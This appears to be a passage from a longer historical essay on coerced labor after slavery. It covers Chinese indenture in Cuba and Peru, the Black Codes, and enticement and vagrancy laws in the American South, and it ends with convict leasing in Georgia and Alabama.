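Cuban planters began importing Chinese laborers while they still owned slaves. Hu-DeHart, in *Chinese Coolie Labor in Cuba in the Nineteenth Century*, counts about 125,000 arrivals between 1847 and 1874, nearly all of them men. At least four fifths went to sugar plantations, where they worked and often lived alongside slaves. Slavery in Cuba lasted until 1886, so these men could not have replaced a freed workforce the way Indians partly did in British Guiana.

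Chinese indentured laborers replaced slaves whom Cuban planters could no longer import. Cuba received 30,473 Africans in 1859 and only 145 in 1865, as the illegal slave trade collapsed. Chinese arrivals rose from 2,153 in 1864 to 14,263 in 1867. More than half of the Chinese who came to Cuba arrived in the last ten years of the trade in indentured laborers. Their labor let planters keep expanding sugar production without giving up the slaves they already had.

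The first ship, the *Oquendo*, reached Havana in June 1847 after 131 days at sea. Thousands of people died on the voyages to Cuba. Hu-DeHart puts average mortality at 16 percent, but this may be too high. Ng reports in *The Chinese Commission to Cuba (1874)* that more than 140,000 people set out for Havana, which implies a death rate closer to 11 percent if about 125,000 arrived.

In Havana, dealers auctioned the contracts of newly arrived Chinese workers in the same market where they sold slaves. Legally, the buyer acquired eight years of labor rather than a person. But he could sell the contract or hire it out, so a worker could pass from one employer to another much as a slave could.

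The pay was four pesos a month, plus food, clothing and housing. Each worker also owed 8 to 14 pesos for an advance he had received before sailing, which the planter deducted from his pay at one peso a month. The worker had to make up any days he missed. From 1854 the contract included a clause in which the worker declared that he accepted the salary, although he knew that free workers and slaves earned "much more". (Owners often hired out their slaves, and some slaves kept part of the money.) According to the clause, other benefits made up the difference.

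Cuba's first regulations for Chinese workers, issued in 1849, allowed employers to punish disobedience and running away with flogging, leg irons and the stocks. The Cuban historian Juan Pérez de la Riva found that officials had copied these rules almost word for word from slave law. They added that only a white overseer could flog a Chinese worker, and never in front of slaves. The 1854 regulations banned corporal punishment, but planters largely ignored the ban.

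On paper, a Chinese worker had rights that a slave lacked. He could marry, own property, sue his employer and keep his family together, though in many cases he needed the planter's permission to marry or acquire property. He could also buy his way out of the contract by repaying its purchase price, compensating the planter for the remaining time, and covering the cost of finding a replacement. But he could not do this during the cane harvest or at other urgent times, and the price was usually far more than someone earning four pesos a month could afford. If he left the plantation without written permission, police could arrest him as a runaway.

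### Forced recontracting

The 1854 contract promised that after eight years the worker could work as he wished, and that nobody could make him extend the contract, even on the pretext of debt. In 1860 the government withdrew this promise. Anyone whose contract expired in 1861 or later had to sign a new one or leave Cuba within two months at his own expense, and few men could have saved enough for the passage.

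Local officials made it even harder to leave the plantations. A worker who finished his contract needed a certificate, called a *cédula*, to move around or choose another job. The law required officials to issue it for free, but many demanded between 17 and 140 pesos, which was four months' to almost three years' pay under the original contract. Workers who could not pay went to a municipal depot, where they built public works without wages or waited for a new employer to take them.

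The terms of the new contracts improved for some workers. Hu-DeHart examined a set from 1868, most of which lasted six months or a year. Pay ranged from just over 4 pesos a month to 13, and two men who signed with the same employer received 8½ and 12 pesos. She concludes that workers had some leverage, since planters could not impose one wage on everybody. But being able to negotiate pay did not mean they could refuse the job, since many of them had no lawful way to remain in Cuba without another contract.

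Another route opened around 1870, when free Chinese contractors, many of them formerly indentured, began organizing gangs of workers and hiring them out to plantations for a particular job or period. The contractor negotiated the terms and handled food, tools and discipline. Planters found these gangs useful but complained that runaways could hide in them. In 1872 a census counted 34,408 Chinese under contract and another 7,036 runaways still at large. The government banned the gangs to keep control of the bound workers, then allowed them again in 1879, when planters were short of labor.

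### The Cuba Commission and the end of the trade

Foreign diplomats and newspapers had criticized the trade for years. British subjects had to withdraw from it in the 1850s, and most of it moved to Macau, a Portuguese colony on the Chinese coast. In 1873 the Chinese government decided to send a commission to Cuba. Chen Lanbin led it. He was an official from Guangdong, the province most of the laborers came from. His two fellow commissioners, one British and one French, worked for China's customs service. Robert Hart, who ran that service, prepared 51 questions for the commission.

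The commission worked in Cuba from 17 March to 8 May 1874 and collected 1,176 individual testimonies. According to Ng, almost 90 percent of the witnesses testified that they had not consented to go to Cuba. Many showed the commissioners wounds that they blamed on their employers, including lost ears, fingers and teeth. Of the witnesses, 676 had finished their first contract, and all but five of them then had to work for the state through the depots. Ng reports that less than 2 percent of the Chinese who went to Cuba ever returned home.

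The commissioners did not choose a random sample, and their witnesses were only about 2 percent of the Chinese then in Cuba. People with complaints had more reason to come forward, but there was also pressure to stay silent. Spanish officials set the hours for visits to prisons and warehouses, the commissioners had to arrange plantation visits with the owners, and a worker who spoke out risked punishment after the commissioners left. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The accounts of forced recontracting are easier to trust, because the law of 1860 required recontracting.

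The Cuba Commission's report, *Chinese emigration*, came too late to be the main reason the trade stopped. Chinese officials gave it to foreign diplomats in February 1875, and Portugal had closed the trade through Macau in 1874. Hansard records a minister telling the British Parliament in June 1876 that China had halted the traffic two and a half years earlier. The report mattered more to laborers already in Cuba. In a treaty of 1877, Spain agreed to release those still under contract and pay for former laborers to return home. China opened a consulate in Havana in 1879, but in the 1880s its officials were still monitoring people who had not finished their contracts.

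### Peru

Peru came closer to replacing slaves directly with indentured workers. It imported Chinese laborers from 1849 to 1874 and freed its last slaves in 1854. Buyers at the ports paid about 300 pesos for each man's eight-year contract, according to the encyclopedia article *Chinese Labor (Peru)*, and plantation owners housed the workers in former slave barracks. The historian Gonzales notes that the Chinese workers also built railroads and dug guano, the seabird droppings that Peru sold as fertilizer.

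Some early voyages were catastrophic. *Coolie Ships of the Chinese Diaspora* records that 45 percent of the passengers on the *Lady Montague*, the first vessel bound for the Chincha guano islands, died in 129 days. Death rates remained high on land. Hwang, in *Chinese in Peru in the 19th century*, writes that more than 100,000 people arrived and that nearly half had died by 1876, when the census counted 49,956 Chinese. The census missed some people, and others may have left Peru, but few could afford the passage home, so deaths probably account for most of the difference.

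### Was it a new system of slavery?

Hugh Tinker took Russell's phrase for the title of his 1974 history of Indian indenture, *A New System of Slavery*. He argued that planters had recreated much of slavery through deceptive recruitment, confinement to the estate and punishment by the courts. David Northrup disagreed in *Indentured Labor in the Age of Imperialism* (1995). He compared indentured migrants with others who crossed oceans in the same period, and thought most indentured migrants had more in common with free European migrants than with enslaved Africans.

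Tinker and Northrup disagree partly because they emphasize different evidence. Tinker relied heavily on official inquiries, complaints and correspondence, which were often written because something had gone wrong. Northrup gave more weight to what large numbers of migrants did. Many signed second indentures, some returned to India with savings, and a few went home and later emigrated again. These choices would be hard to explain if every migrant had found life in the colonies as bad as slavery.

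But reindenture is ambiguous evidence. A worker might have signed again because the pay was good, or because she needed to support herself for five more years before she qualified for a free passage. Savings are evidence only about people who lived long enough and earned enough to save. Neither reindenture nor savings shows whether a recruit understood what she was agreeing to when she first signed. The court records cannot show how many workers avoided trouble and found the bargain worthwhile.

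Historians of Cuba have had a similar argument. Pérez de la Riva called the system Chinese slavery and thought planters wanted to make the worker a "permanent slave". Manuel Moreno Fraginals, a historian of Cuban sugar, saw the Chinese as an early step toward the wage labor he thought mechanized mills required. The ethnologist Denise Helly found some support for this at the La Ponina plantation, where 430 Chinese and 252 Black workers ran the evaporating room in 1860. But Rebecca Scott, a historian of Cuban emancipation, found that most Chinese did the same unskilled work as slaves and that mills mechanized with both. She pointed out that a planter who bought a contract, like one who bought a slave, had tied up money in a worker he had to feed even when there was nothing to do.

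Rosemarijn Hoefte has also challenged the idea of steady progress from slavery to free labor. KITLV's *New article by Rosemarijn Hoefte on indentured labor* summarizes her argument that indenture was not simply a stage between the two, because enslaved, indentured and free people often worked in the same place. In *A New System of Slavery at Age Fifty* (2024), Richard Allen asks researchers to look beyond the plantations and pay more attention to women. So many of the surviving court cases come from sugar estates that conclusions based on them may not apply to every migrant.

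The evidence from British Guiana is strong enough to call indenture there coerced labor during the five-year term, whatever the worker thought when she signed. An employer who could have her jailed for staying home was obtaining her work by threat of punishment. Indenture still differed importantly from slavery, because the term normally ended and her children did not belong to the planter. Cuba's law of 1860 removed much of that difference, because a man who completed the eight years he had agreed to could still have to work for somebody.

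### How indenture weakened freed workers

Indenture gave planters more workers, and these workers could not legally stop working when everyone else did. A free laborer who threatened to leave at harvest had much less bargaining power when the estate could cut and mill most of its cane without her.

Two strikes in British Guiana show the change. In 1842 freed workers struck against lower wages and strict new work rules, and the planters had to back down. In 1846 Britain passed a law that gradually ended the tariff advantage of its colonies' sugar, exposing planters to competition from slave-grown sugar. The planters cut wages by about a quarter, and freed workers struck again in early 1848 but lost. Immigrants from India, Madeira and Africa kept many estates running during the strike, although falling sugar prices had also left planters with less money to offer. Economists have since tried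 to measure how much immigration lowered Caribbean wages.

The conflict also made colonial officials more willing to accept indenture. *Worthy of Freedom* (Connolly, 2024) argues that officials and planters redefined free labor to suit the needs of capital and empire. The Ameena Gafoor Institute's interview with Connolly, *‘Worthy of Freedom’*, connects the growth of indenture to struggles between planters and freed people after Britain moved to free trade. Once officials classed a five-year contract with prison penalties as free labor, planters could use it against freed workers without formally returning to slavery.

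Employers could also benefit from hostility between Black and Asian workers. Hu-DeHart writes that white Cubans quickly learned to exploit tension between Black and Chinese workers. In British Guiana, a freed woman could blame an Indian laborer for the fall in her wages, though he might be unable to leave his job. Both would have gained from higher pay, but he could be imprisoned for joining her in a strike.

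Many freed people kept their village houses and gardens, and some continued to take better-paid jobs cutting cane or working in the sugar factories. Immigration may have saved some of these jobs by keeping struggling estates open. But the estates now needed freed people less, so freed people could demand less from them.

Freed people also helped to pay for the immigration. Planters usually covered the larger share of the cost through fees and special taxes, and the colonial treasury paid much of the rest, commonly about a third of the total in British Guiana. Much of the treasury's revenue came from duties on imported food and other goods, so a freed woman who bought flour or salt fish helped pay for the passage of a worker whom planters had brought in partly to hold down her wages.

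## The Black Codes and the labor laws that followed them

Planters in the American South also talked of importing Chinese laborers after the Civil War, but few came. Cotton still depended on the people the war had freed, and planters doubted they would stay. *The Mississippi Black Code (1865)*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, quotes a prominent Mississippian who had "but little faith" in Black labor without laws requiring workers "to remain in one place and labor". Southern legislatures began to pass such laws, the Black Codes, in November 1865, before the Thirteenth Amendment took effect.

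Mississippi's legislature passed the first Black Code after the Civil War. President Andrew Johnson had let the defeated states form new governments on easy terms, and the elections of October 1865 put many former Confederates in office, including the new governor, Benjamin Humphreys. According to EBSCO's *Mississippi Enacts First Post-Civil War Black Code*, nearly half the legislators wanted to return Black people to almost the position they had held under slavery, while Humphreys pressed for some basic rights for them. Mississippi Encyclopedia's *Black Codes* records that the committee that wrote the laws warned they might "seem rigid and stringent".

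### Rights and duties in Mississippi

The main statute, approved on 25 November 1865, was called An Act to Confer Civil Rights on Freedmen. Bartels's *Black Code of Mississippi (25 November 1865)* reprints it with the acts on apprenticeship and vagrancy. The act let freed people marry each other, go to court and own personal property. They could testify in civil cases in which a Black person was a party, and in criminal cases in which a white person was accused of harming a Black person. But no Black person could rent or lease land outside an incorporated town, in a state where most people lived by farming. A family that rented twenty acres could have raised its own cotton, so the ban pushed families back toward working for a landowner.

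Every Black person also needed a lawful home or job on the second Monday of each January, starting on 8 January 1866, with written proof. The proof could be a labor contract or a license to do odd jobs, which the issuing official could revoke. A contract for more than a month had to be in writing, and an official or two disinterested white people had to read it to the worker. That gave people who could not read some protection against fraud. But a worker who quit early without "good cause", which the act did not define, lost all the wages he had earned that year. A planter could therefore gain by mistreating workers until they quit once the crop was in, if the local justice of the peace then took his side.

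The apprenticeship act required officials to report every Black minor who was an orphan or whose parents could not or would not support them. A court then bound the child to a master, until age twenty-one for boys and eighteen for girls. The court did not need the parents' consent, and it had to prefer the child's former owner if it considered him suitable. The master had to provide food, clothing and medical care, and have children under fifteen taught to read and write, but he did not have to pay wages. He could whip the child as a father could, and could pursue a runaway. Slavery had left most freed parents with nothing, so the support requirement put a great many families at risk of losing their children.

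### A worker who leaves in June

Imagine a man named Isaac who signs a contract in January 1866 for $10 a month, payable at the end of the year. By mid-June the planter owes him about $50. An overseer hits him, and Isaac walks away.

Isaac would lose the $50 unless a justice accepted the blow as good cause for leaving. Some workers would have accepted that loss, so the act also provided for their arrest. Officials had to return a deserter to his employer, and any private person could do so. Someone who caught Isaac thirty miles away would earn $5 plus ten cents a mile, or $8, and the planter could deduct this from Isaac's wages. Isaac could appeal, but a court could send him back to the same plantation while it considered the case.

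Even if a deserting worker was never caught, a planter who would gladly pay him $12 a month to hoe cotton risked a fine of $25 to $200, plus damages to the first employer, for knowingly hiring him. A storekeeper who knowingly sold him bread committed the same offense. A recruiter who tempted him to work outside Mississippi and did not pay the resulting fine could be jailed for up to six months, three times the maximum for recruiting within the state.

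Isaac cannot rent a field, and in town he needs a license even for odd jobs. Without work he is a vagrant, and a court can fine him up to $50 and jail him for ten days. (In the version of the act in Gillman and colleagues, the fine is $150.) If he does not pay within five days, the sheriff must hire him out to whoever will pay the fine and costs in return for the shortest period of work. Working off $50 at his old wage would take five months and keep him in the fields well into the cotton harvest. The sheriff must also give preference to any existing employer. The planter Isaac fled could try to claim that preference, pay the fine and deduct it from Isaac's wages.

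Isaac also has a twelve-year-old son, whom he can hardly support while working off a fine. A court could bind the boy to his former owner for nine years.

Even a worker who never left his employer could be hired out. Another law, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi*, fined Black people for offenses such as "insulting gestures" and preaching without a license, and let officials hire out those who did not pay. The vagrancy act taxed Black adults up to a dollar a year to support the Black poor. A person could lose their liberty for failing to pay this tax, because nonpayment counted as evidence of vagrancy.

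Isaac's best chance was to wait until his contract ended in December, when he could lawfully choose another employer as long as he signed by the January deadline. For those few weeks, planters who needed workers had to compete for him.

### South Carolina's masters and servants

South Carolina's code followed on 21 December 1865 and named Black workers "servants" and their employers "masters". According to the extracts in Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *South Carolina's 'Black Code'*, farm servants had to work from sunrise to sunset and could not leave the premises or receive visitors without the master's permission. Anyone who wanted to work independently at something other than farming needed a license from a judge. The license cost $10 a year for a carpenter or other craftsman and $100 a year for a shopkeeper, which was ten months of Isaac's wages.

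South Carolina's code was clearer than Mississippi's about when a servant could leave. The full text, in a newspaper digitized by the University of South Carolina Libraries, lists as grounds bad or insufficient food, an unjustified assault on the servant or his family, the master's violation of the servant's marriage, and failure to pay wages when due. A servant who left for one of these reasons could also claim the wages he had earned. On paper, Isaac would have had a better case in South Carolina.

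But he would have had to prove it to a local judge or magistrate, and if he failed, he could be whipped or fined and sent back. Britain had at least sent special magistrates from outside to decide disputes during apprenticeship. South Carolina also barred a servant from making a new contract unless he showed a discharge from his former master, a judge or a magistrate. If no one else could lawfully hire a worker who had left, his employer did not have to find him.

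### How the federal government overrode the codes

The Union army, which still occupied the South, responded before Congress did. On 17 January 1866, General Daniel Sickles, who commanded in South Carolina, ordered that all laws apply equally to everyone. His order, reprinted by Dickinson College, also opened every trade to Black workers without special fees, banned the whipping of adults, and made it an offense for employers to combine to hold down wages.

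However, he did not give freed people an unconditional right to refuse work. His officers would enforce fairly made labor contracts and could hire out vagrants for up to a year, but not people who had looked hard for work and found none. Freed people living on a plantation had to leave within ten days if they refused to work there on terms approved by the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that assisted former slaves and supervised their contracts.

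The army went further in Virginia, where its commander forbade anyone to apply the state's newly passed vagrancy act to Black people (*General Alfred H. Terry, General Order Number Four, Headquarters, Department of Virginia*). The act applied to people of any race. It counted as vagrants people who could not support their families and refused to work for the "usual and common wages" in their area. A justice could hire out a vagrant for up to three months. A vagrant who ran away owed another month without pay, in ball and chain if the justice allowed it.

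Terry noted that employers in many counties had agreed to pay freedmen less than masters had once received for hiring out slaves. That rate had become the usual wage there, so the law made any man who held out for more a criminal. Terry expected that employers elsewhere would be tempted to make similar agreements, and he concluded that the law would create "slavery in all but its name". According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Vagrancy Act of 1866*, supporters replied that the law covered everyone regardless of race. Nobody knows how widely officials enforced it, but it remained law.

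In Mississippi, federal officials at first helped enforce state law. According to a digest of Freedmen's Bureau letters on FromThePage, the Bureau's office there ordered "the State law" on labor into force on 31 December 1865 and adopted no rules of its own because it considered that law ample. The digest does not name the statute, but Mississippi had enacted its new labor code five weeks earlier.

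Congress passed the Civil Rights Act over Johnson's veto in April 1866. The act made Black Americans citizens, gave them the same right as white citizens to make contracts, sue, testify, and buy or lease land, and subjected them only to the same punishments. An official who denied these rights under a state law could go to prison for a year. The act voided the openly racial parts of the codes, including Mississippi's ban on renting farmland. In 1867 Congress put every former Confederate state except Tennessee under military rule and required new constitutions that let Black men vote. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in July 1868, forbade states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, a guarantee that a later Congress could not repeal by ordinary legislation.

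### The same restrictions in neutral words

The guarantee of equal treatment kept states from outlawing idleness only for Black men, but they could still outlaw it for everyone and let sheriffs choose whom to arrest. White Democrats regained control of the Southern legislatures during the 1870s and brought back many of the labor laws without the racial wording.

Vagrancy laws punished people for having no visible work or income. The definitions were vague, so officials could enforce the laws when planters wanted workers and ignore them otherwise. A conviction could lead to forced labor for a private employer. Mississippi's 1865 law covered "rogues and vagabonds" and "common railers and brawlers", phrases that came from much older English law. A Jacksonville, Florida, ordinance still used those phrases when the Supreme Court struck it down in 1972, in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville*.

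Enticement laws penalized employers who hired a worker already under contract to someone else. They deterred planters from offering higher pay, while vagrancy laws deterred workers from holding out for it. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) reports that every Southern state except Tennessee made enticement a crime again after the war. An Arkansas law of 1905, as amended in 1923, set fines of $25 to $500 and also made the new employer liable for any advances the old one had given the worker.

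Court cases show how these laws worked. In March 1885 an Alabama laborer, Dan Ellington, left an employer named Ivey more than four months before his contract ended, and William Tarpley hired him. Tarpley argued that he had not known about the contract, but Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that this was no defense. Any planter who hired a stranger was therefore taking a risk. South Carolina's highest court held in 1890 that the state's law covered sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields for part of the crop. In North Carolina in 1911, John Bridges quit after a dispute over wages, and his former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

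Legislatures also tried to stop recruiters from hiring workers away to other states. Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration* describes how cotton planters, railroads and mining companies sent paid recruiters, called emigrant agents, into the South to hire Black workers. Several Southeastern states made these agents buy expensive licenses. Georgia charged $500 a year for each county, and the Supreme Court upheld the charge in *Williams v. Fears* (1900). In the 1920s, *Time* reported that a court in Greensboro, North Carolina, had fined a Black man named Charles Hampton $500 for "secretly enticing" ten workers to take a train to Pennsylvania.

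### Measuring the effect of enticement fines

Historians have long disagreed about how well these laws kept workers from moving. W. E. B. Du Bois called the South an "armed camp for intimidating black folk". The economic historian Gavin Wright answered that it "was not a prison".

Naidu used enticement fines to test the question because officials were more likely to enforce them as written. White planters brought these cases, usually against other white planters, who could afford to pay. He could learn much less from the size of vagrancy fines, because a poor worker couldn't pay either $100 or $1,000, and sheriffs enforced those laws selectively.

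His most direct evidence comes from Jefferson County, Arkansas, where an interviewer in the late 1930s asked farmers about each year of their working lives. Naidu used the histories of 172 Black farmers, some going back to 1890. He compared sharecroppers, who usually had yearly contracts that the law covered, with other farmers as the state changed its maximum fine. He also allowed for lasting differences between individuals and for events that affected everyone in a given year.

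In an average year, 17 percent of sharecroppers moved. A 10 percent higher fine reduced that share by about half a percentage point, or 3 percent of the usual rate. (Naidu's abstract gives the reduction as 12 percent, which does not match his results.) His estimate implies that doubling the fine from its average of $126 would cut the share who moved to between 13 and 14 percent. He gives the figure as 12 percent, but he measured the fine on a logarithmic scale, on which each further dollar matters less. When fines rose, sharecroppers also became less likely to move up to renting or owning land.

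Arkansas changed the fine only twice in this period, so some other event that affected sharecroppers at the same time could explain part of the result. The Depression is an unlikely explanation, because the effect was similar when Naidu left out the years after 1930. The data also depend on farmers' memories of moves they had made decades earlier.

He then compared farm wages in the eleven former Confederate states from the mid-1870s to 1930. A 10 percent higher enticement fine was associated with wages 0.11 to 0.17 percent lower, so doubling the fine would have lowered wages by only about 1 percent. Naidu thinks the true effect was larger, because his wage data cover day laborers and the fines mainly restricted sharecroppers. Higher enticement fines were not associated with higher license fees for emigrant agents, so the lower wages probably don't just reflect a general increase in planters'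 power.

Finally, he used the 1940 census to study Black men in farming. Pay rose less with age for those who had spent their working lives under higher fines. This fits his explanation that workers normally raise their pay by accepting better offers. When fines were high, planters who could not be sure a worker was free to leave made fewer offers, so workers had fewer chances to raise their pay.

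### Why so many still moved

Many freed people changed employers and moved to other states. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott, cited in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), found that Mississippi planters paid 50 percent more than South Carolina planters in the boom of 1867. About 20,000 freed people moved to Mississippi between 1870 and 1880, and similar numbers went to Texas and to Arkansas. Alabama lost more than 35,000. Lebergott argued that landowners in the older states had to raise wages and offer larger shares of the crop to keep their workers. A 1914 report on Georgia that Naidu quotes describes planters who were more annoyed than surprised when their entire workforce left overnight.

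Part of this movement happened before Democratic legislatures had rebuilt the labor laws, so that part is not evidence that those laws failed. But migration continued under them, and roughly 1.5 million Black Southerners left the region between 1910 and 1940.

Naidu's findings are compatible with this. He measured how much a higher fine reduced movement, and even by his largest estimate, about one sharecropper in eight still moved each year. A planter could prosecute a neighbor who hired his sharecropper in June, but after the harvest, when the contract expired, the sharecropper could lawfully go elsewhere. Day laborers without long contracts could leave at almost any time.

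Timing still mattered, because a planter with unweeded cotton in June might pay a good deal for another worker, while a family in January needed a place to live before spring and had little time to bargain. The law penalized offers made during the growing season, which removed some of the best ones. It helped a planter much less after the contract expired, unless the sharecropper still owed him money.

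## Convict leasing in the American South

A laborer convicted of a crime could lose even the chance to change employers each January. Under convict leasing, a private employer, called the lessee, paid the state or county for a prisoner's work and usually paid the prisoner nothing.

### From arrest to the mine

In 1908, officers in Shelby County, Alabama, arrested a young Black man named Green Cottenham for vagrancy. The court sentenced him to 30 days of hard labor. He also owed fees to the sheriff, the clerk and the witnesses, and working them off extended his sentence to almost a year. According to Carmack's *Convict Labor System*, the county leased him for $12 a month.

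Cottenham and more than 40 other Shelby County men went to the Pratt mines near Birmingham that winter. According to the website of the journalist Douglas Blackmon's book Slavery by Another Name, which draws on the county's jail log, nearly half the men were serving time for jumping a freight train. Others had been convicted of gambling, adultery and "assault with a stick".

Many of the people arrested for riding freight trains without paying may have been guilty, since the practice was common. But leasing made it profitable to arrest poor people. Sheriffs and clerks in much of the South lived largely on fees charged to people who were convicted. A man with no money normally couldn't pay them, but when a mining company leased him, its monthly payments covered the fees.

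The same thing happened to women. In 1893 the journalist Ida B. Wells retold a newspaper interview with a young Black woman in Mississippi, which Abolition Notes' *The Convict Lease System* reprints. Court costs and other charges had extended her sentence for fighting from six months to 18. She lost a baby after her keepers tied her up by the thumbs for not finishing a day's work.

A lessee normally fed, clothed, guarded and punished the prisoners himself. He might also hire them out to a sub-lessee, who had no agreement with the state. In 1884 a group of Mississippi prisoners returned to the main prison at Jackson from a sub-lessee's plantation in such bad condition that the legislature investigated (Mt. Zion Memorial Fund, 2017).

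The Thirteenth Amendment's exception for crime made all this lawful, because it did not limit who could profit from convicts' labor or who could force them to work. Representative John Kasson argued in Congress that the exception covered only hard labor in a state prison under state officers. Courts did not adopt his reading, and in 1871 Virginia's highest court called a convict "the slave of the State".

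### Georgia

The Union army had overridden the Black Codes, but it also helped to start convict leasing. In May 1868 General Thomas Ruger, Georgia's provisional governor, leased 100 prisoners to the Georgia and Alabama Railroad for one year at a price of $2,500, or about $2 a month for each man. Serafini notes in *The New South and the New Slavery* that the contract promised "able-bodied and healthy Negro convicts".

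A year later, Georgia leased all 393 prisoners in its penitentiary to another railroad contractor at no charge. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Convict Lease System*, officials were worried about the cost of running the penitentiary, so even a free lease saved money. Prisoners laid the foundation for more than 450 miles of track in three years. Later lessees put them to work in coal mines, brickyards and quarries.

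In 1876 Georgia's legislature approved convict leases of at least twenty years, and three companies agreed to pay a total of $500,000 over that time. By 1894 the state had about 2,000 felons, almost all of them leased, so the companies were paying roughly $1 a month for each. Because the total price was fixed, each extra prisoner cost the companies only his upkeep.

The lessees were powerful men. Joseph E. Brown, a former governor who became a US senator, owned the Dade Coal Company, also known as "Penitentiary Company No. 1". In July 1886, 109 prisoners at his mines barricaded themselves in their quarters and demanded better food, an end to whipping and the dismissal of a cruel overseer, according to Who Built America?'s *Convict Leasing in the South*.

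Brown defended whipping the next year, in a speech that appears in Who Built America?'s *Senator Joseph Brown Defends Convict Leasing*. He argued that an employer could not threaten leased convicts with prison because they were already in it, which left "no other alternative but the strap". Dismissal was no threat to them either, and Brown did not consider paying them to work.

State supervision was weak. An 1881 law allowed only one person in each camp to punish prisoners, which led to a specialist known as the "whipping boss". In 1908 a legislative inquiry heard that lessees were also paying the wardens the state employed to oversee the camps. The Weekly People's *Georgia's Disgrace* (1908) reported that a coroner's jury had blamed one death on "drinking too much water". The newspaper was socialist and biased against employers, but the testimony came from the legislature's own inquiry.

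By 1880 more than nine in ten Georgia convicts were Black, and Black people were over 12 times as likely as white people to be in prison. *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South* (2018) found that Black men were at the greatest risk of imprisonment where they had escaped dependent farm work. Landowners who still had dependent workers had little reason to send them to a mine. The pattern suggests that leasing punished people whom planters could no longer control, although places where Black men were more independent may have differed in other ways, such as having more police.

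### Alabama

Alabama began leasing convicts for profit during a fiscal crisis in 1875. Its warden sorted state prisoners into three classes by strength and skill and charged for them accordingly, earning the state between $11,000 and $12,000 in the first year. Counties saw this and made their own leases, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*. By the 1880s, nearly all of the several thousand prisoners worked in coal mines around Birmingham.

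In 1888 the Tennessee Coal, Iron, and Railroad Company (TCI) won a ten-year contract to lease every able-bodied state prisoner in Alabama. It paid $9 to $18.50 a month for each, many times the price in Georgia, and ran its own prisons at the mines. Prisoners who finished their daily quota could earn cash for overtime. By one estimate, half of those released stayed near Birmingham to work as free miners.

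More than 90 percent of state prisoners and 95 percent of county prisoners were Black, according to the encyclopedia. The Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021) gives slightly lower figures for state prisoners in most years. In 1896, for example, 87.5 percent of state prisoners were Black, compared with about 45 percent of the population.

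According to the treasurer's reports cited in the same compilation, convict labor never supplied more than 25 percent of Alabama's revenue, a peak it reached in 1918. Before 1896 the share was between 2 and 7 percent. The popular claim that leasing supplied nearly 73 percent in 1898, which appears in Alabama Digital Humanities Center's *Convict Lease System* and elsewhere, is therefore wrong. Equal Justice Initiative's *A Different Kind of Slavery* puts the share at about a third in 1912, based on $1 million in prison labor profits, but state revenue averaged about $6 million a year in that period, so $1 million was closer to a sixth.

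Even the 25 percent figure overstates the state's gain, because by 1918 the state was running mines itself and spending much of the income on operating them. Net profit was about 9 percent of state revenue from 1911 to 1918. However, these figures exclude county leases, so they understate what local officials stood to lose if leasing ended.

### The incentive of a temporary holder

*One Dies, Get Another* (Mancini, 1996) takes its title from a phrase that summed up some lessees' attitude to prisoners. Justice Miller thought that owners' financial interest had protected slaves. Lessees had less of that interest, because when a prisoner died they lost only his labor for the rest of his sentence.

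Suppose a slave would sell for $1,000, and driving him harder would add ten percentage points to his chance of dying this year. The owner's expected loss is $100, so he profits only if the harder driving brings in more than that. Now suppose a lessee makes $10 a month from a prisoner with ten months left to serve. The lessee would lose $100 if the prisoner died today, so the same added risk costs him at most $10. The lessee also loses nothing if the prisoner's health fails a week after release.

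The phrase exaggerates how easily lessees could replace people. TCI already had every able-bodied state prisoner, so a death left it one worker short until the courts convicted somebody else. Lessees also wanted to keep skilled men. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, coal officials often faked reports of bad conduct to lengthen the sentences of experienced miners, but often sent sick and dying prisoners home. Both practices fit the theory that a prisoner's treatment depended on how much work he could still do.

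### What the death figures show

| Leased prisoners | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, first year of leasing | 1868–69 | 16, from at least 100 prisoners |
| Greenwood and Augusta Railroad, South Carolina | 1877–80 | 44.9 percent of those sent |
| Alabama state prisoners in mines | Two years to 1896 | 233, or about 7 percent a year |
| Alabama county prisoners in mines | Two years to 1896 | 181, or about 12 percent a year |

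The Alabama percentages are based on the assumption that the mines held as many prisoners throughout the two years as they did in 1896, when they held 1,710 state prisoners and 745 county prisoners. The South Carolina figure comes from earlier research cited in *No Exceptions* (Davidson, 2025). The Georgia deaths are striking because the first contract was for healthy men.

A review of *One Dies, Get Another* on EH.net puts the death rate among leased convicts at about ten times that of prisoners in states that did not lease. That ratio cannot hold everywhere. In 1895 a health officer found a death rate of 90 per 1,000 at the Coalburg mine. If prisons in states that did not lease lost 10 people per 1,000 each year, Coalburg's rate would be nine times theirs, and the rate for Alabama's state prisoners would be four to seven times theirs. Some deaths also went uncounted because dying men were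 sent home.

Leased prisoners died at appalling rates, but it is hard to tell how many of those deaths resulted from the lessees' short-term interest in them. Coal mining and railroad building killed free workers too. Prisoners in crowded camps caught diseases from one another, and some arrived already ill. A direct test would need to compare death rates among slaves and leased prisoners who did the same work in the same place and years.

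The gap between Alabama's state and county prisoners is more informative, because both groups worked for lessees in mines. From 1885 a capable chief inspector, Reginald Dawson, reduced state prisoners' workloads and punishments. He also gave each prisoner a card showing his release date, so he could complain if the company kept him too long. County prisoners had much less protection. Inspection probably saved lives, though the groups worked in different mines, and county prisoners served shorter sentences, so they had less time to learn how to avoid accidents.

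### Why leasing lasted longer in some states

Public horror alone rarely ended a lease. Mississippi's legislature learned of the abuses in 1884, but the state did not ban leasing until its 1890 constitution, and the ban took effect only at the end of 1894.

Free miners pushed Tennessee to abolish convict leasing, which it did in 1896. In 1891 coal companies at Coal Creek began replacing them with convicts, and the miners repeatedly attacked and burned the stockades that held the prisoners. The state had to send in its militia, so the public paid heavily for labor that was cheap for the mine owners. Picturing Black History's *Convict Leasing After Slavery* also credits prison reformers and Black activists such as Wells with the wave of state bans that began in the 1890s.

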